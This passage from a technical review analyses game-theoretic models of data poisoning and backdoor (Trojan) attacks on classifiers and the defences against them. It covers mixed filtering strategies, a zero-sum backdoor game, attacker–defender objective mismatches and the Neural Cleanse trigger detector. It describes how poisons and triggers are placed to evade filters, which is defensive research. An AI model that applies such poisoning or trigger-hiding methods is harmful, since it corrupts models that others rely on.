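Here $E(r)$ is the damage done by a surviving point at radius $r$, and $\Pr[\theta \ge r]$ is the chance that it survives. If their product were higher at one radius than at another, the attacker would put no poison at the radius where it was lower. The defender could then loosen the filter there a little and keep more genuine data without giving the attacker a better option. Since the defender could improve the strategy this way, it can't be part of an equilibrium.

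Ou and Samavi add that the attacker may spread the poison over these radii in any combination. All these combinations give the attacker the same payoff against the defender's mix, but an equilibrium also requires that the defender have no reason to change. In the example, the attacker therefore has to put the poison far out a quarter of the time. If it were always near the centre, the defender would switch to the wide filter and lose only 4. A defender who just wants to limit the worst case can use the mix regardless.

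An equilibrium in mixed strategies always exists when each player has finitely many moves, but here the players can choose from infinitely many radii. The payoff also jumps, because a tiny change in the filter can remove all the poison at its edge. Ou and Samavi therefore use Reny's 1999 theorem for games with such jumps. The theorem requires that each player can secure nearly the same payoff even if the opponent's choice shifts slightly. The attacker can do this by moving the poison slightly inwards, and the defender by tightening the filter slightly. The theorem also places a technical condition on the two payoffs together, which every zero-sum game meets. The existence proof therefore assumes that the game is zero-sum, and would need another argument without that assumption.

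To find a mix, Ou first estimates $E$ and $\Gamma$ by experiment and decides how many radii to use. An algorithm starts with a set of radii, calculates the probabilities that satisfy the condition, and then adjusts the radii step by step to reduce the defender's expected loss. That loss is easy to write down. Poison at the smallest radius always survives, and every other radius in the mix is equally profitable for the attacker, so the loss is

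$$N\,E(r_{min}) + \sum_i p_i\, \Gamma(r_i),$$

where $N$ is the number of poisoned points, $p_i$ is the probability of using radius $r_i$, and $r_{min}$ is the smallest radius.

### Fixed and mixed filters on real data

Ou and Samavi tested the method on Spambase, a public collection of 4,601 emails labelled as spam or not. They trained an SVM on 3,220 of them and tested it on the other 1,381. The attacker controlled 20% of the training data. The researchers first measured accuracy under various fixed filters against an attacker who knew the setting, used the results to estimate $E$ and $\Gamma$, and then ran the algorithm. It gave these mixes, where the strength of a filter is the percentage of the data it removes:

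| Filters in the mix | Strengths | Probabilities | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 5.8%, 15.7% | 51.2%, 48.8% | 85.6% |
| Three | 5.8%, 9.4%, 16.3% | 33.3%, 33.3%, 33.4% | 86.1% |

According to the thesis, the best fixed filter, which removes 20% of the data, gave 84.8%. Using four or five filters brought hardly any further improvement.

Ou then compared mixed and fixed filters in other settings. In some experiments, the defender uses a small set of clean data to set up the filter, then applies the filter to all data that arrives later. Ou also tried a filter based on principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the genuine data varies most. This filter is stricter in directions where genuine data varies little. The digits in the table are handwritten 1s and 7s, and the scores are percentages.

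| Data and filter | Clean data to start with | Strengths in the mix (probabilities) | Score of the mix | Best fixed strength | Score of the fixed filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spambase, distance | Yes | 0.05% (86.6%), 4.6% (12.1%), 8.1% (1.3%) | 82.6 | 10% | 81.8 |
| Digits, distance | Yes | 0% (83.8%), 26.5% (7.4%), 30.7% (8.8%) | 91.8 | 0% | 91.5 |
| Spambase, PCA | Yes | 0.4% (43.9%), 3.3% (29.7%), 7.1% (26.4%) | 86.3 | 10% | 86.2 |
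| Digits, PCA | Yes | 1.3% (23.4%), 2.5% (33.9%), 3.4% (42.7%) | 96.0 | 10% | 95.5 |
| Spambase, distance | No | 5.8% (33.3%), 9.4% (33.3%), 16.3% (33.4%) | 86.1 | 20% | 84.8 |
| Spambase, PCA | No | 3.0% (42.6%), 15.4% (26.6%), 28.4% (18.4%), 40.8% (12.4%) | 88.8 | 10% | 88.3 |

The mix scores higher every time, which Ou takes as confirmation of the method, but the margins are small. With 1,381 test emails, an accuracy of about 85% has a standard error of about one point, and the largest gain is 1.3 points, or 18 emails. The difference may be less uncertain than this suggests if both defences were tested on the same emails, but Ou reports repeated runs only for the PCA filter without clean starting data.

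The fixed filters also seem to have been tested only at multiples of 10%, since the best one is a multiple of 10% in all six rows and the thesis's charts are marked in steps of ten. The algorithm could choose any strength. In three of the rows, every filter in the mix lies between 0% and 10%, but Ou doesn't report how a fixed filter of 3% or 5% would have done. Some of the mix's advantage may therefore come from a finer choice of strength rather than from randomising.

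In the first four rows, the score is not simply accuracy. A defender who keeps receiving data could protect the existing model by rejecting everything new, which would defeat the purpose of collecting it. Ou therefore deducts 0.2 points for each per cent of genuine data that the filter removes. The accuracy and the share of genuine data removed, in per cent, were as follows:

| Data and filter | Accuracy, mix | Accuracy, fixed | Removed, mix | Removed, fixed |
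|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spambase, distance | 82.7 | 83.5 | 0.89 | 8.7 |
| Digits, distance | 92.8 | 91.5 | 10.6 | 0.02 |
| Spambase, PCA | 87.3 | 88.8 | 5.0 | 8.7 |
| Digits, PCA | 98.9 | 99.5 | 14.6 | 19.9 |

In three of the four cases, the fixed filter is more accurate, and the mix scores higher only because it keeps more genuine data. For Spambase with the distance filter and for the digits with PCA, the fixed filter would beat these mixes if the deduction were below about 0.1 points for each per cent of genuine data removed, though a different deduction would also lead the algorithm to a different mix. The defender chooses the deduction of 0.2, and the zero-sum form assumes that the attacker gives lost genuine data the same weight.

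Two of the scores don't follow from Ou's rule. For the digits with the distance filter, 92.8 minus 0.2 times 10.6 is 90.7, not 91.8, which would put the mix behind the fixed filter. The error may be in the 10.6%, though. Judging by the strengths and probabilities in the mix, it should remove about 4.7% of the data, which would give a score of 91.9. For Spambase with PCA, the rule gives the fixed filter 87.1 instead of 86.2, which would again put the mix behind. The 8.7% removed in that row matches the distance filter's figure and may have been copied by mistake, since removing 13% would produce the printed score. Without the underlying data, it is unclear whether mixing helped in these two cases.

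The deduction also explains an apparent disagreement with Steinhardt and colleagues, who had found that the digits were well protected when the defender knew the true centroids. Ou's distance filter could also preserve accuracy on the digits, but only by rejecting more than half of the genuine data, which Ou counted as a failure. Steinhardt and colleagues had assumed that filtering hardly affects the clean data, which in Ou's terms means $\Gamma$ is close to zero.

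Pure equilibria were less rare than the 2019 paper predicted. In four of the ten cases that Ou solved, the equilibrium was a single filter setting. Two of these cases used a filter that removes points with a high loss under a model trained on the clean starting data. This filter stopped most of the damage while removing 9% of the genuine emails and 0.6% of the genuine digits. However, Ou located $T_a$ and $T_d$ from measured curves. For the digits with PCA and no clean starting data, both were around 30%, but the settings were ten per cent apart, which is too far apart to show that the two radii are exactly equal.

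### What the published probabilities imply

The indifference condition also lets us work backwards from the probabilities in a mix to the algorithm's estimate of how much more damage poison would do at one radius than at another. The two mixes from 2019 make a good test because they involve the same emails, the same kind of model and the same attack.

In the mix of two filters, poison at the edge of the 5.8% filter survives with probability 0.512, and poison at the edge of the 15.7% filter always survives. The condition is therefore

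$$0.512 \cdot E(5.8\%) = E(15.7\%), \qquad \frac{E(5.8\%)}{E(15.7\%)} \approx 1.95.$$

In the mix of three,

$$0.333 \cdot E(5.8\%) = 0.666 \cdot E(9.4\%) = E(16.3\%), \qquad \frac{E(5.8\%)}{E(16.3\%)} \approx 3.0.$$

The two mixes have the same outermost radius and almost the same innermost one, yet the ratio of damage at the outermost radius to damage at the innermost rises from about 2 in the mix of two to 3 in the mix of three. If poison at the 5.8% edge does 100 units of damage, the mix of two implies 51 units at 15.7%, while the mix of three implies 50 at 9.4% and 33 at 16.3%. Damage would then stay level or rise slightly between 9.4% and 15.7%, and fall by a third over the next 0.6 percentage points. That pattern is implausible, so at least one of the mixes probably fails the condition that an equilibrium requires.

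Ou and Samavi don't print the values of $E$ they used, so we can only guess at the cause. The algorithm may have stopped too early. Three probabilities of almost exactly one third look more like a starting point than a solution, although this could be a coincidence. The estimates may also have differed between the two runs.

Another limitation, which Ou and Samavi acknowledge, is that they estimated $E$ and $\Gamma$ from experiments with fixed filters. In these experiments, poison at the 15.7% edge is always tested against a filter that removes 15.7% of the data. When the defender mixes filters, the same poison is up against the looser filter about half the time. The model then trains on more genuine data, and the poison makes up a smaller share of the total. Ou observes in the thesis that removing genuine points can make the remaining poison more harmful, so $E$ depends on the filter as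 well as the radius, but the formula for the indifference condition does not include this dependence.

An error in $E$ also affects the reported accuracy of a mix. The researchers tested each mix against poison near any of its filter edges, reasoning that all the edges were equally good for the attacker. If $E$ is actually 3 times as large at the outer radius as at the inner one, the outer radius in the two-filter mix is worth $3 \times 0.512 \approx 1.5$ times as much to the attacker. An attacker who noticed this would put all the poison near the outer radius and could do more damage than the 85.6% accuracy suggests.

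The defender's estimate of the damage therefore seems to be unreliable even for an availability attack.

### A zero-sum game for backdoors

*Strategic safeguarding* (Kallas, Le Roux and colleagues, 2024, *EURASIP Journal on Information Security*) models backdoor attacks as a zero-sum game. The attacker wants a network that classifies handwritten digits to read any digit with a faint pattern, either a wave or a gradual ramp in brightness, as a 3. To do this, the attacker adds the pattern to some of the training images of 3s and leaves their labels unchanged. The attacker chooses how strong to make the pattern during training and during use. In a second version of the game, the attacker also chooses what share of the 3s to poison.

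The defender tries to subtract the pattern from every image before the network sees it. If $\hat{x}_t$ is the defender's estimate of the trigger and $\Delta_{def}$ is the strength of the defence, an image $x$ becomes

$$x_{clean} = \frac{x - \Delta_{def}\, \hat{x}_t}{1 - \Delta_{def}}.$$

With a good estimate, this restores the original image. With a poor estimate or too much strength, it damages ordinary images.

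Both sides want the network to be accurate on ordinary images, so their interests are partly shared. Kallas and colleagues fit this into a zero-sum game with a single payoff, based on the attack success rate (ASR):

$$u_A = \begin{cases} \text{ASR} & \text{if clean accuracy is above } 90\%, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases} \qquad u_D = -u_A.$$

Below 90%, the defender rejects the network and the attack achieves nothing. This threshold replaces the weight $\mu$ that an attacker puts on staying hidden.

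Since ASR can't be negative, the defender's best possible payoff is 0, which they get whenever they reject the network. In one version of the game, the attacker poisoned 5% of the 3s with the wave. At equilibrium, the attacker used the faintest pattern available and the defender used the strongest defence. Kallas and colleagues measured an accuracy of 81% after the defence, compared with 99% for a clean network without it. A pattern so faint on so few images can hardly have caused this drop, so the defence must have caused nearly all of it. Under this payoff, that is a perfect result for the defender, even though they have lost the use of the network. Kallas and colleagues acknowledge that a zero-sum game doesn't capture situations in which both sides lose.

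Where the defender did accept the network, the attack had largely failed. With half of the 3s poisoned, the defender's equilibrium strategy was to use a weak defence 72% of the time and the strongest one 27% of the time. The network then read 11.5% of the images with the wave as a 3, but it also gave that answer for 10.6% of the images without it. About a tenth of handwritten digits in the dataset are 3s, so the success rate apparently includes images that the network read correctly. The equilibrium payoff of 0.105 is therefore mostly this base rate. (The tables print it as −0.105 for the attacker, which the formula doesn't allow.)

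The researchers could solve this game because they knew the attack. For each pair of strategies, they trained a network on images with the real pattern, added the pattern to test images, and counted how often the network classified them as 3. A defender would need to know the trigger and the target label to fill in the same table.

The knowledge also enters through the defender's estimate of the trigger, which Kallas and colleagues model as

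$$\hat{x}_t = \alpha\Delta\, x_t + (1 - \alpha\Delta)\, \bar{x}.$$

Here $x_t$ is the true trigger, $\bar{x}$ is random noise, $\alpha$ is the share of the target class that the attacker poisoned, and $\Delta$ is the strength of the pattern in training. The idea is that a heavier attack leaves clearer traces, which is plausible. With half of the 3s poisoned at a strength of 0.2, the estimate is 10% trigger and 90% noise. But the simulated defender receives this noisy copy of the trigger without having to search for it, and already knows that the attacker added a fixed pattern to the images.

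Kallas and colleagues also tested a defender who guesses wrongly and subtracts a ramp when the attacker has used a wave. The attacker's payoff rose surprisingly little, from 0.108 to 0.119 in the version where the attacker chooses how much to poison. The researchers attribute the small effect to the two patterns being fairly similar. Another reason for caution is that the payoffs in the table still came from the real wave and the real target label, so the equilibrium strategy reflects how well each strength of the wrong defence works against the true attack. A defender who was mistaken about the trigger would have calculated the payoffs from the ramp as well, and could have chosen a different strength.

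## What happens to the game when the defender has to approximate the objective?

Ou remarks that the game may stop being zero-sum if the defender has to approximate $O_A$, but leaves that case outside the scope of the thesis. The value of analysing it would depend heavily on how good the approximation is.

This remark could describe two situations. In one, the players' goals are not opposites. A Trojan attacker and the network's owner, for example, both want the network to stay accurate on ordinary inputs. Better information about $O_A$ would not make this game zero-sum, because the players would still share that interest.

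In the other case, the game is still zero-sum, but the defender is wrong about the payoffs. The defender wants to keep $O_A$ low but doesn't know what it is, so it plans with an approximation $\hat{O}$ instead. Better information about $O_A$ would therefore help.

A more basic problem with Ou's example is that the defender's moves are filter radii, while the victim of Liu and colleagues' attack has no training set to filter. The victim downloads a finished network, and the attacker keeps the data used to retrain it. This defender could search the network for a trigger, retrain it on trusted data, screen its inputs, or decide not to use it. Ou's measurements of the harm filters cause and prevent don't help in choosing between these options. The arguments below work for any list of moves, but the list has to contain the moves the defender can actually make.

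### Costs that depend on one player's move

Some differences between the players' interests don't matter. Suppose that the attacker makes move $a$, the defender makes move $d$, and the damage is $L(a,d)$. The attack costs the attacker $c(a)$ in effort or risk, and the defence costs the defender $\Gamma(d)$, for example in lost genuine data. The payoffs are

$$u_A = L(a,d) - c(a), \qquad u_D = -L(a,d) - \Gamma(d).$$

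They add up to $-c(a)-\Gamma(d)$, which changes with the moves, so the game is not zero-sum.

If the players move simultaneously, neither can influence the other's move. Adding $\Gamma(d)$ to the attacker's payoff therefore raises all of the attacker's options by the same amount, and the best option stays the best. Adding $c(a)$ to the defender's payoff is harmless for the same reason. After both additions, the attacker's payoff is

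$$V(a,d) = L(a,d) - c(a) + \Gamma(d)$$

and the defender's is $-V(a,d)$. This new game is zero-sum and has exactly the same equilibria as the old one, including those in mixed strategies. Multiplying all of one player's payoffs by a positive number doesn't change the equilibria either.

Ou's assumption that the attacker benefits when a filter discards genuine data is therefore harmless. The example with two filters from the previous section shows this. If the attacker gains nothing from the 3 points' worth of genuine data that the tight filter removes, the payoffs are:

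| | Wide filter | Tight filter |
|---|---|---|
| Poison far out | Attacker gains 12, defender loses 12 | Attacker gains 0, defender loses 3 |
| Poison near the centre | Attacker gains 4, defender loses 4 | Attacker gains 4, defender loses 7 |

The attacker is indifferent when the defender uses the wide filter with probability $p$ such that $12p = 4$, so $p$ is 1/3, as before. The defender is still indifferent when the attacker puts the poison far out a quarter of the time, and still loses 6 on average. Only the attacker's average gain changes, from 6 to 4.

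Ou's deduction of 0.2 points for each per cent of genuine data removed therefore only has to reflect the defender's priorities, and the attacker may value that data differently or not at all. Ou's proof that a mixed equilibrium exists also holds for an attacker who cares only about the damage the poison does, because any equilibrium of the zero-sum game is also an equilibrium of the game against this attacker.

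The attacker's own costs are different, because $c(a)$ affects which attack they choose. Suppose that placing poison far out costs the attacker 9 points. They would then gain at most 3 from it and at least 4 from poison near the centre, so they would always place it near the centre. A defender who knew this would always use the wide filter and lose 4, while one who didn't would keep mixing the filters and lose 6. A smaller cost matters less in this example. With a cost of 2, the equilibrium probability of the wide filter rises from 1/3 to 1/2, but the defender's average loss at equilibrium is still 6.

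For a Trojan, the shared interest in clean accuracy is harmless as long as the attack and the defence each lower clean accuracy by an amount that doesn't depend on the other. The attacker's dislike of the total loss then splits into a part that belongs in $c(a)$ and a part that depends only on the defender's move, and the defender's dislike splits in the same way. This condition fails if the defender rejects any network below a certain accuracy, as in Kallas and colleagues' model. A small loss of accuracy may then do the attacker no harm or ruin the attack, depending on where the defender sets the threshold.

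### Which games are equivalent to zero-sum games?

*Strategically zero-sum games* (Moulin and Vial, 1978) introduced a class of games that need not be zero-sum but call for the same strategies as a zero-sum game. Under its definition, two games are equivalent if each player ranks their own mixed strategies the same way in both, whatever the opponent does. According to *Rank Reduction in Bimatrix Games* (2019), which restates Moulin and Vial's theorem, the only changes that preserve these rankings are multiplying a player's payoffs by a positive number and adding an amount that depends only on the opponent's move.

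Players with exactly opposite preferences have even less freedom. In a strictly competitive game, any change in the two players' mixed strategies either leaves both average payoffs as they were or raises one and lowers the other. The game theorist Robert Aumann had stated that such games are zero-sum if one measures the payoffs suitably, but he gave no proof. Adler, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou (2009), in *A Note on Strictly Competitive Games*, supplied one for games with finitely many moves. If $A$ is the table of the attacker's gains and $B$ the table of the defender's losses, then

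$$B = \lambda A + \mu U,$$

where $\lambda$ is a positive number, $\mu$ is any number, and every entry of $U$ is 1. The players may use different units and start counting from different points, but there is no other difference between the tables. Khan, Pedersen and Schrittesser (2024), in *Two-Person Adversarial Games are Zero-Sum*, extended the result to games with infinitely many moves, such as a choice among all possible filter radii.

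The filter game above is equivalent to a zero-sum game, even though it is not strictly competitive. When the poison is near the centre, switching from the tight filter to the wide one saves the defender 3 points without changing the attacker's payoff. Zero-sum methods can therefore work even when the players' interests are not exactly opposed.

The attacker and defender can rank the outcomes in opposite orders and still have a common interest. Suppose a Trojan can fail, succeed completely, or become public after the attacker has used it only a little. The attacker gains 0, 10 and 1 in these cases. The defender loses 0, 10 and 9, the last because they have to withdraw the product. Both players would prefer an even chance of failure or complete success to the Trojan becoming public, since the attacker would gain 5 on average instead of 1, and the defender would lose 5 instead of 9. To discover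 this common interest, the defender has to know how much the attacker values each outcome, not just how they rank them.

### When the defender moves first

Adding $c(a)$ to the defender's payoff was harmless because the defender couldn't influence $a$. A defender who leads in a Stackelberg game can influence which attack the attacker chooses, so it has to count the actual loss from each one. A website that hosts models and publishes its inspection policy is in this position.

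In the filter example with a penalty of 2 to the attacker for placing poison far out, suppose the defender announces that they will use the wide filter with probability $p$. Far poison is then worth $12p-2$ to the attacker, and near poison is worth 4. For any $p$ below 1/2, the attacker chooses near poison and the defender loses $7-3p$. Announcing a probability just under 1/2 therefore reduces the defender's loss to about 5.5, compared with 6 when both sides move at once. Analyzing the equivalent zero-sum game would lead to the wrong conclusion that the announcement gains nothing.

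This advantage depends on predicting the attacker's response, and even a small error can greatly increase the defender's loss. Suppose the attacker's real cost is 1.9 instead of 2. At a probability just under 1/2, the attacker now slightly prefers far poison, and the defender loses about 7.5, which is 2 more than before. The defender could allow for this error by announcing a probability of 0.45, which makes near poison the better choice for the attacker as long as the cost is above 1.4. The loss would then be 5.65, so in this example the margin of safety adds only about 0.15 to the loss the defender would have if the prediction were correct.

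### How much an error in the objective can cost

A defender who plans for the worst case is less sensitive to small errors. Suppose that the players' interests are exactly opposed and that the approximation is never off by more than $\varepsilon$:

$$|\hat{O}(a,d) - O_A(a,d)| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every attack } a \text{ and defence } d.$$

Let $\hat{d}$ be the defence with the smallest worst case according to $\hat{O}$, and let $d^*$ be the one with the smallest worst case according to $O_A$. Either may be a mixed strategy, since averaging can't make the error larger. Then

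$$\max_a O_A(a,\hat{d}) \le \max_a \hat{O}(a,\hat{d}) + \varepsilon \le \max_a \hat{O}(a,d^*) + \varepsilon \le \max_a O_A(a,d^*) + 2\varepsilon.$$

The outer steps use the limit on the error, and the middle step holds because $\hat{d}$ is the best choice according to $\hat{O}$. The defender's worst-case loss is therefore at most $2\varepsilon$ above the optimum, and it can be that high. If two defences have true worst cases of 10 and 12, errors of 1 could make both look like 11, and the defender might choose the worse one.

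For an availability attack, $\varepsilon$ may be small enough for this guarantee to be useful, because the defender can measure the accuracy that the attacker is trying to reduce. For a Trojan, $\varepsilon$ can be far too large. Suppose the defender uses the average error as $\hat{O}$, but the attacker's real objective is the success rate. Gu and colleagues' yellow square raised the average error by 0.7 points and had a success rate of 90.3%, so $\varepsilon$ is at least 89.6 points. The guarantee then allows the loss to be 179 points above the optimum, which is useless because the success rate can't exceed 100%.

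The approximation can fail in this way and still be almost perfect on average. For example, if one input in a million is triggered, a defender who correctly predicts the network's answer to every other input has an average error of only one in a million, even if every prediction on $D_{trig}$ is wrong.

If $\hat{O}$ never underestimates the damage, the true worst-case damage can't exceed what the defender calculated, even if some of the estimates are much too high. Steinhardt and colleagues' upper bounds for availability attacks have this property. But a defender who overestimates everything may give up too much for safety, for example by assuming that every downloaded network contains a perfect Trojan and refusing to use any.

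### Planning with the defender's own losses

A defender can also plan without $\hat{O}$. They can list the possible attacks, estimate their loss from each one under each defence, and choose the minimax strategy for those losses. The estimates must cover everything the defender would lose, including the harm from triggered errors. If the estimates are right, the strategy's limit on the average loss holds for every attack on the list, whatever the attacker's reasons for choosing it.

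Consider an invented company that trains a network on data from outside. It can afford either a strict filter for the data or a thorough scan of the finished network for triggers. An attacker can poison the data to lower the network's accuracy, or use the data to insert a Trojan. The company's true losses are:

| | Filter | Scan |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy poisoning | 10 | 30 |
| Trojan | 60 | 10 |

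If the company measures damage only by clean accuracy, it puts the loss from a Trojan at 2 under either defence, because a Trojan hardly changes clean accuracy. By that measure, the worst-case loss is 10 with the filter and 30 with the scan, so the company always filters, even though its true worst-case loss is then 60.

With the true losses, the company should choose at random whether to filter. If it filters with probability $p$, its average loss is $30-20p$ against accuracy poisoning and $10+50p$ against a Trojan. Its worst-case average loss is lowest when these are equal, at $p = 2/7$, where both are about 24.3.

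If the company knew that the attacker was interested only in a Trojan, it could do much better by always scanning, which would reduce the loss to 10. This game is not zero-sum, because accuracy poisoning would harm the company without benefiting the attacker. The minimax strategy protects against an attack that this attacker would never make, and the company pays 14.3 points for the unnecessary protection. The options compare as follows:

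| Strategy | Loss from accuracy poisoning | Loss from a Trojan |
|---|---|---|
| Always filter | 10 | 60 |
| Always scan | 30 | 10 |
| Filter with probability 2/7 | 24.3 | 24.3 |

Wrongly expecting accuracy poisoning is the more serious mistake about the objective. A company that makes it loses 60, while one that wrongly expects a Trojan loses 30, only 5.7 more than the minimax strategy guarantees.

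Knowing the objective doesn't always help this much. Suppose accuracy poisoning is worth 8 to the attacker under either defence, and a Trojan is worth 50 if the company filters and 5 if it scans. At equilibrium, the company filters with probability 1/15, which makes the two attacks worth the same to the attacker. The attacker chooses the Trojan with probability 2/7, and the company's average loss is again 24.3. The minimax strategy would guarantee the same average loss without knowing the attacker's payoffs. It is also safer, because a company that filters with probability 1/15 would lose an average of 28.7 if the attacker always poisoned for accuracy. In this game, the company gains from knowing the objective only if it can rule out one of the attacks.

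Minimax still requires the company to know which attacks are possible and how much loss each would cause. The figure of 60 is hard to estimate without knowing what a trigger could make the network do. An incomplete list of attacks is also a problem. Suppose the company adds to its list a Trojan that the scan can't detect, with a loss of 60 under either defence. The worst case is now 60 whatever the company does, so every strategy is equally good by the minimax standard. To choose between them, the company would need some idea of how likely each kind of attacker is.

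If the company downloads a finished network instead, the filter is no longer an option in the table. The company then has to compare scanning with options such as retraining the network or not using it, and it needs new estimates for all of them.

### A detection game with different objectives

In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2017), Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio give the attacker and the defender different payoffs and solve the resulting game exactly. The defender watches a system's users and has to decide which are attackers. This means weighing detection against false alarms, much as someone scanning networks for triggers would, although the game involves no poisoning or Trojans.

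A user is an attacker with probability $p$. The attacker chooses a pattern of behaviour $v$, which brings a reward $R(v)$, and pays a cost $c_d$ if the defender flags it. With $f(v)=1$ for patterns that the defender flags and 0 for the rest, the payoffs are

$$u_A = R(v) - c_d f(v), \qquad u_D = -u_A - \frac{1-p}{p}\, c_{fa} \sum_{v'} P_N(v') f(v').$$

$P_N(v')$ is the probability that an ordinary user shows pattern $v'$, and $c_{fa}$ is the penalty for a false alarm. The last term, like $\Gamma(d)$ above, depends only on the defender's choice, here $f$, so the game is equivalent to a zero-sum one. Dritsoula and colleagues criticise earlier work for pessimistically assuming that the players have opposite objectives. Their model departs from that assumption only in the false-alarm penalty, and they solve it by solving the equivalent zero-sum game.

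They found that the defender should usually randomise, and needs to consider only rules that flag every pattern whose reward to the attacker exceeds a threshold. With 101 possible patterns, this reduces the number of rules to consider from $2^{101}$ to at most 102.

The probabilities follow from indifference, as in Ou's model. If the attacker is willing to use two neighbouring reward levels $r_{i-1}$ and $r_i$, the higher risk of detection at $r_i$ must exactly cancel the extra reward. The defender therefore uses the threshold $r_i$ with probability

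$$\beta_i = \frac{r_i - r_{i-1}}{c_d}.$$

The defender must in turn be willing either to flag level $r_i$ or to let it pass, so the benefit of catching attackers there has to equal the cost of the false alarms. The attacker therefore uses that level with probability

$$\alpha_i = \frac{1-p}{p}\cdot\frac{c_{fa}}{c_d}\, P_N(r_i).$$

Attackers thus imitate ordinary users over most of the range they use, making each level more common by the same factor. The formulas differ at the ends of the range.

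In one of Dritsoula and colleagues' examples, a user can access a target up to 100 times, and ordinary users average 20 accesses. A fifth of users are attackers. An attacker gains 1 from each access and loses 120 if detected, while the defender loses 140 for each false alarm. The formulas imply that attackers make at least 23 accesses. The defender uses each threshold from 24 to 100 with probability 1/120 and flags nobody the remaining 36% of the time. An attacker who makes 100 accesses therefore escapes 36% of the time, even though ordinary users almost never make that many. The attacker still has no reason to prefer 100 accesses, because any number from 23 to 100 gives an average net gain of 23.

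The defender calculates its probabilities from the attacker's rewards and the penalty for detection, so it has to know both. Suppose the defender in this example thinks the penalty is 240 when it is actually 120. The formulas then give each threshold from 22 to 100 a probability of 1/240. The attacker's best response is to make all 100 accesses, for an average net gain of 60.5, more than double what it could gain if the defender had the correct penalty.

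The harm to the defender can differ from the attacker's reward. Dritsoula and colleagues point out that if pattern $v$ does harm $D(v)$ instead of $R(v)$, the difference depends only on the attacker's move, so it doesn't affect the defender's choice. They also show that the defender's equilibrium strategy maximises the defender's minimum payoff, so it offers protection whatever the attacker does. That guarantee is for the payoff $u_D$ above. If the harm differs from the reward, the equilibrium strategy stays the same but may no longer be the best protection against an attacker who behaves unexpectedly.

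All of this assumes that the attacker keeps the reward even after detection. Dritsoula and colleagues say this is reasonable for malicious apps, which have often made money by the time an app store removes them, but not for spam that a filter stops before anyone reads it. A Trojan that the defender finds before using the network resembles the blocked spam, so the reward and the harm both depend on whether the defence works. In general, such a game is equivalent to a zero-sum one only if the harm is the same multiple of the reward for every attack. This would not usually be true if the attacker cares about one junction and the defender is responsible for every junction in the city.

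### A poisoning game with different objectives

In *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022) give the network's owner and the attacker different objectives in a real poisoning attack, specifically an availability attack. The owner trains the network to minimise the loss on clean and poisoned data together, while the attacker tries to maximise the loss on a separate set of clean examples.

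The owner, as defender, also wants a low loss on clean examples. But they optimise the wrong function, because the loss on the poisoned training set is a misleading estimate of the loss on clean examples.

Lu and colleagues' attacker moves first and takes the owner's training into account. At each step, the attack program calculates how a small change in the poison would alter the trained weights and, in turn, the loss on the clean examples. A separate network produces all the poisoned images together, which is much faster than optimising them one by one. The attacker doesn't change any labels.

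For comparison, Lu and colleagues tested a zero-sum version in which the attacker maximises the same training loss that the owner minimises. They also tried letting the defender move first in the original version. The table gives results for three models that recognise handwritten digits, with poison equal to 3% of the clean training data. Drops in accuracy are in percentage points, and a negative drop means accuracy rose.

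| Model | Clean accuracy without poison, % | Drop, different objectives | Drop, zero-sum version | Drop, different objectives, defender first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 92.35 | 2.79 | 0.02 | 2.56 |
| Three-layer network | 98.04 | 1.50 | −0.03 | 1.06 |
| Convolutional network | 99.13 | 1.11 | −0.42 | 0.47 |

The zero-sum attack barely affected logistic regression, a model without hidden layers, and slightly improved the other two models. One reason is that the training loss includes the loss on the poison, so an attacker can raise it by adding examples that are hard to learn, even if they don't make the model worse at anything else. A defender who used this attack to estimate the worst case would conclude that 3% poison was harmless to these networks.

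The figure for logistic regression is doubtful, though. Elsewhere in the paper, an attack by Steinhardt and colleagues, which is also zero-sum, lowers the accuracy of the same kind of model by 2.55 points. For the other two models, that attack's results are identical to those in the zero-sum column. The zero-sum objective may work well enough on simple models, for which Steinhardt and colleagues designed their attack. The evidence that it fails on neural networks is more consistent, but comes from only two small networks.

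The attack did less damage to all three models when the defender moved first, so each side did better by moving first. The order wouldn't affect the result in a zero-sum game where the players can announce mixed strategies. Here the objectives differ and the players commit to particular data or weights, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these two differences.

The attacker can also be wrong about the defender. In another experiment, Lu and colleagues' attacker didn't know which model the owner would train and designed the poison for a different one. Poison designed for logistic regression lowered the three-layer network's accuracy by only 0.12 points, compared with 1.50 for poison designed for that network. Poison designed for the convolutional network worked on all three models. It lowered logistic regression's accuracy by 3.22 points, more than the 2.79 from poison designed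 for logistic regression, so a defender who took 2.79 points as the worst case would have underestimated the damage.

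## What do Trojan detectors assume about the objective, and what happens when they are wrong?

Designing a Trojan detector means deciding what it should look for, which requires guessing part of the attacker's objective. The guess is mostly about $D_{trig}$: what the trigger looks like, which inputs it works on, and which answers it produces. A good guess can let a defender find a Trojan without knowing the particular trigger or target label, but if the guess is wrong, the detector may find nothing and the defender may mistake a Trojaned network for a clean one.

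### The smallest patch for every label

Many later detectors build on Neural Cleanse, which Wang and colleagues published in 2019. To use it, the defender needs the trained network and some correctly labelled clean images, but not the training data.

The method compares labels with one another. If a network has a Trojan that responds to a small square, changing only the pixels in that square can make the network read any digit as a 3. Without a Trojan, it usually takes a much larger change to make the network give the same answer for every image.

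The program takes each label in turn and treats it as a possible target. For the label $y_t$, it looks for a pattern $\Delta$, which gives a colour for every pixel, and a mask $m$, which gives a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel. The mask controls how far the pattern replaces the original image:

$$x_\Delta = (1-m)\odot x + m \odot \Delta,$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The program then solves

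$$\min_{m,\,\Delta} \; \sum_{x \in X} L\big(F_{w'}(x_\Delta),\, y_t\big) + \lambda\,|m|.$$

$X$ is the set of clean images, and $|m|$ is the sum of the mask's values, which measures the size of the trigger. The first term is small when the model labels the altered images $y_t$, and the second is small when the mask covers little of the image. The program adjusts $\lambda$ during the search so that the final trigger still works on more than 99% of the images. It changes the pixels while keeping the weights fixed, as Liu and colleagues did when they computed their trigger.

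After doing this for every label, the program has one mask size $s_i$ per label and looks for any that are unusually small. It finds the median size $\tilde{s}$, then the median distance from it, and computes an anomaly index for each label:

$$\frac{|s_i - \tilde{s}|}{1.4826 \cdot \operatorname{median}_j |s_j - \tilde{s}|}.$$

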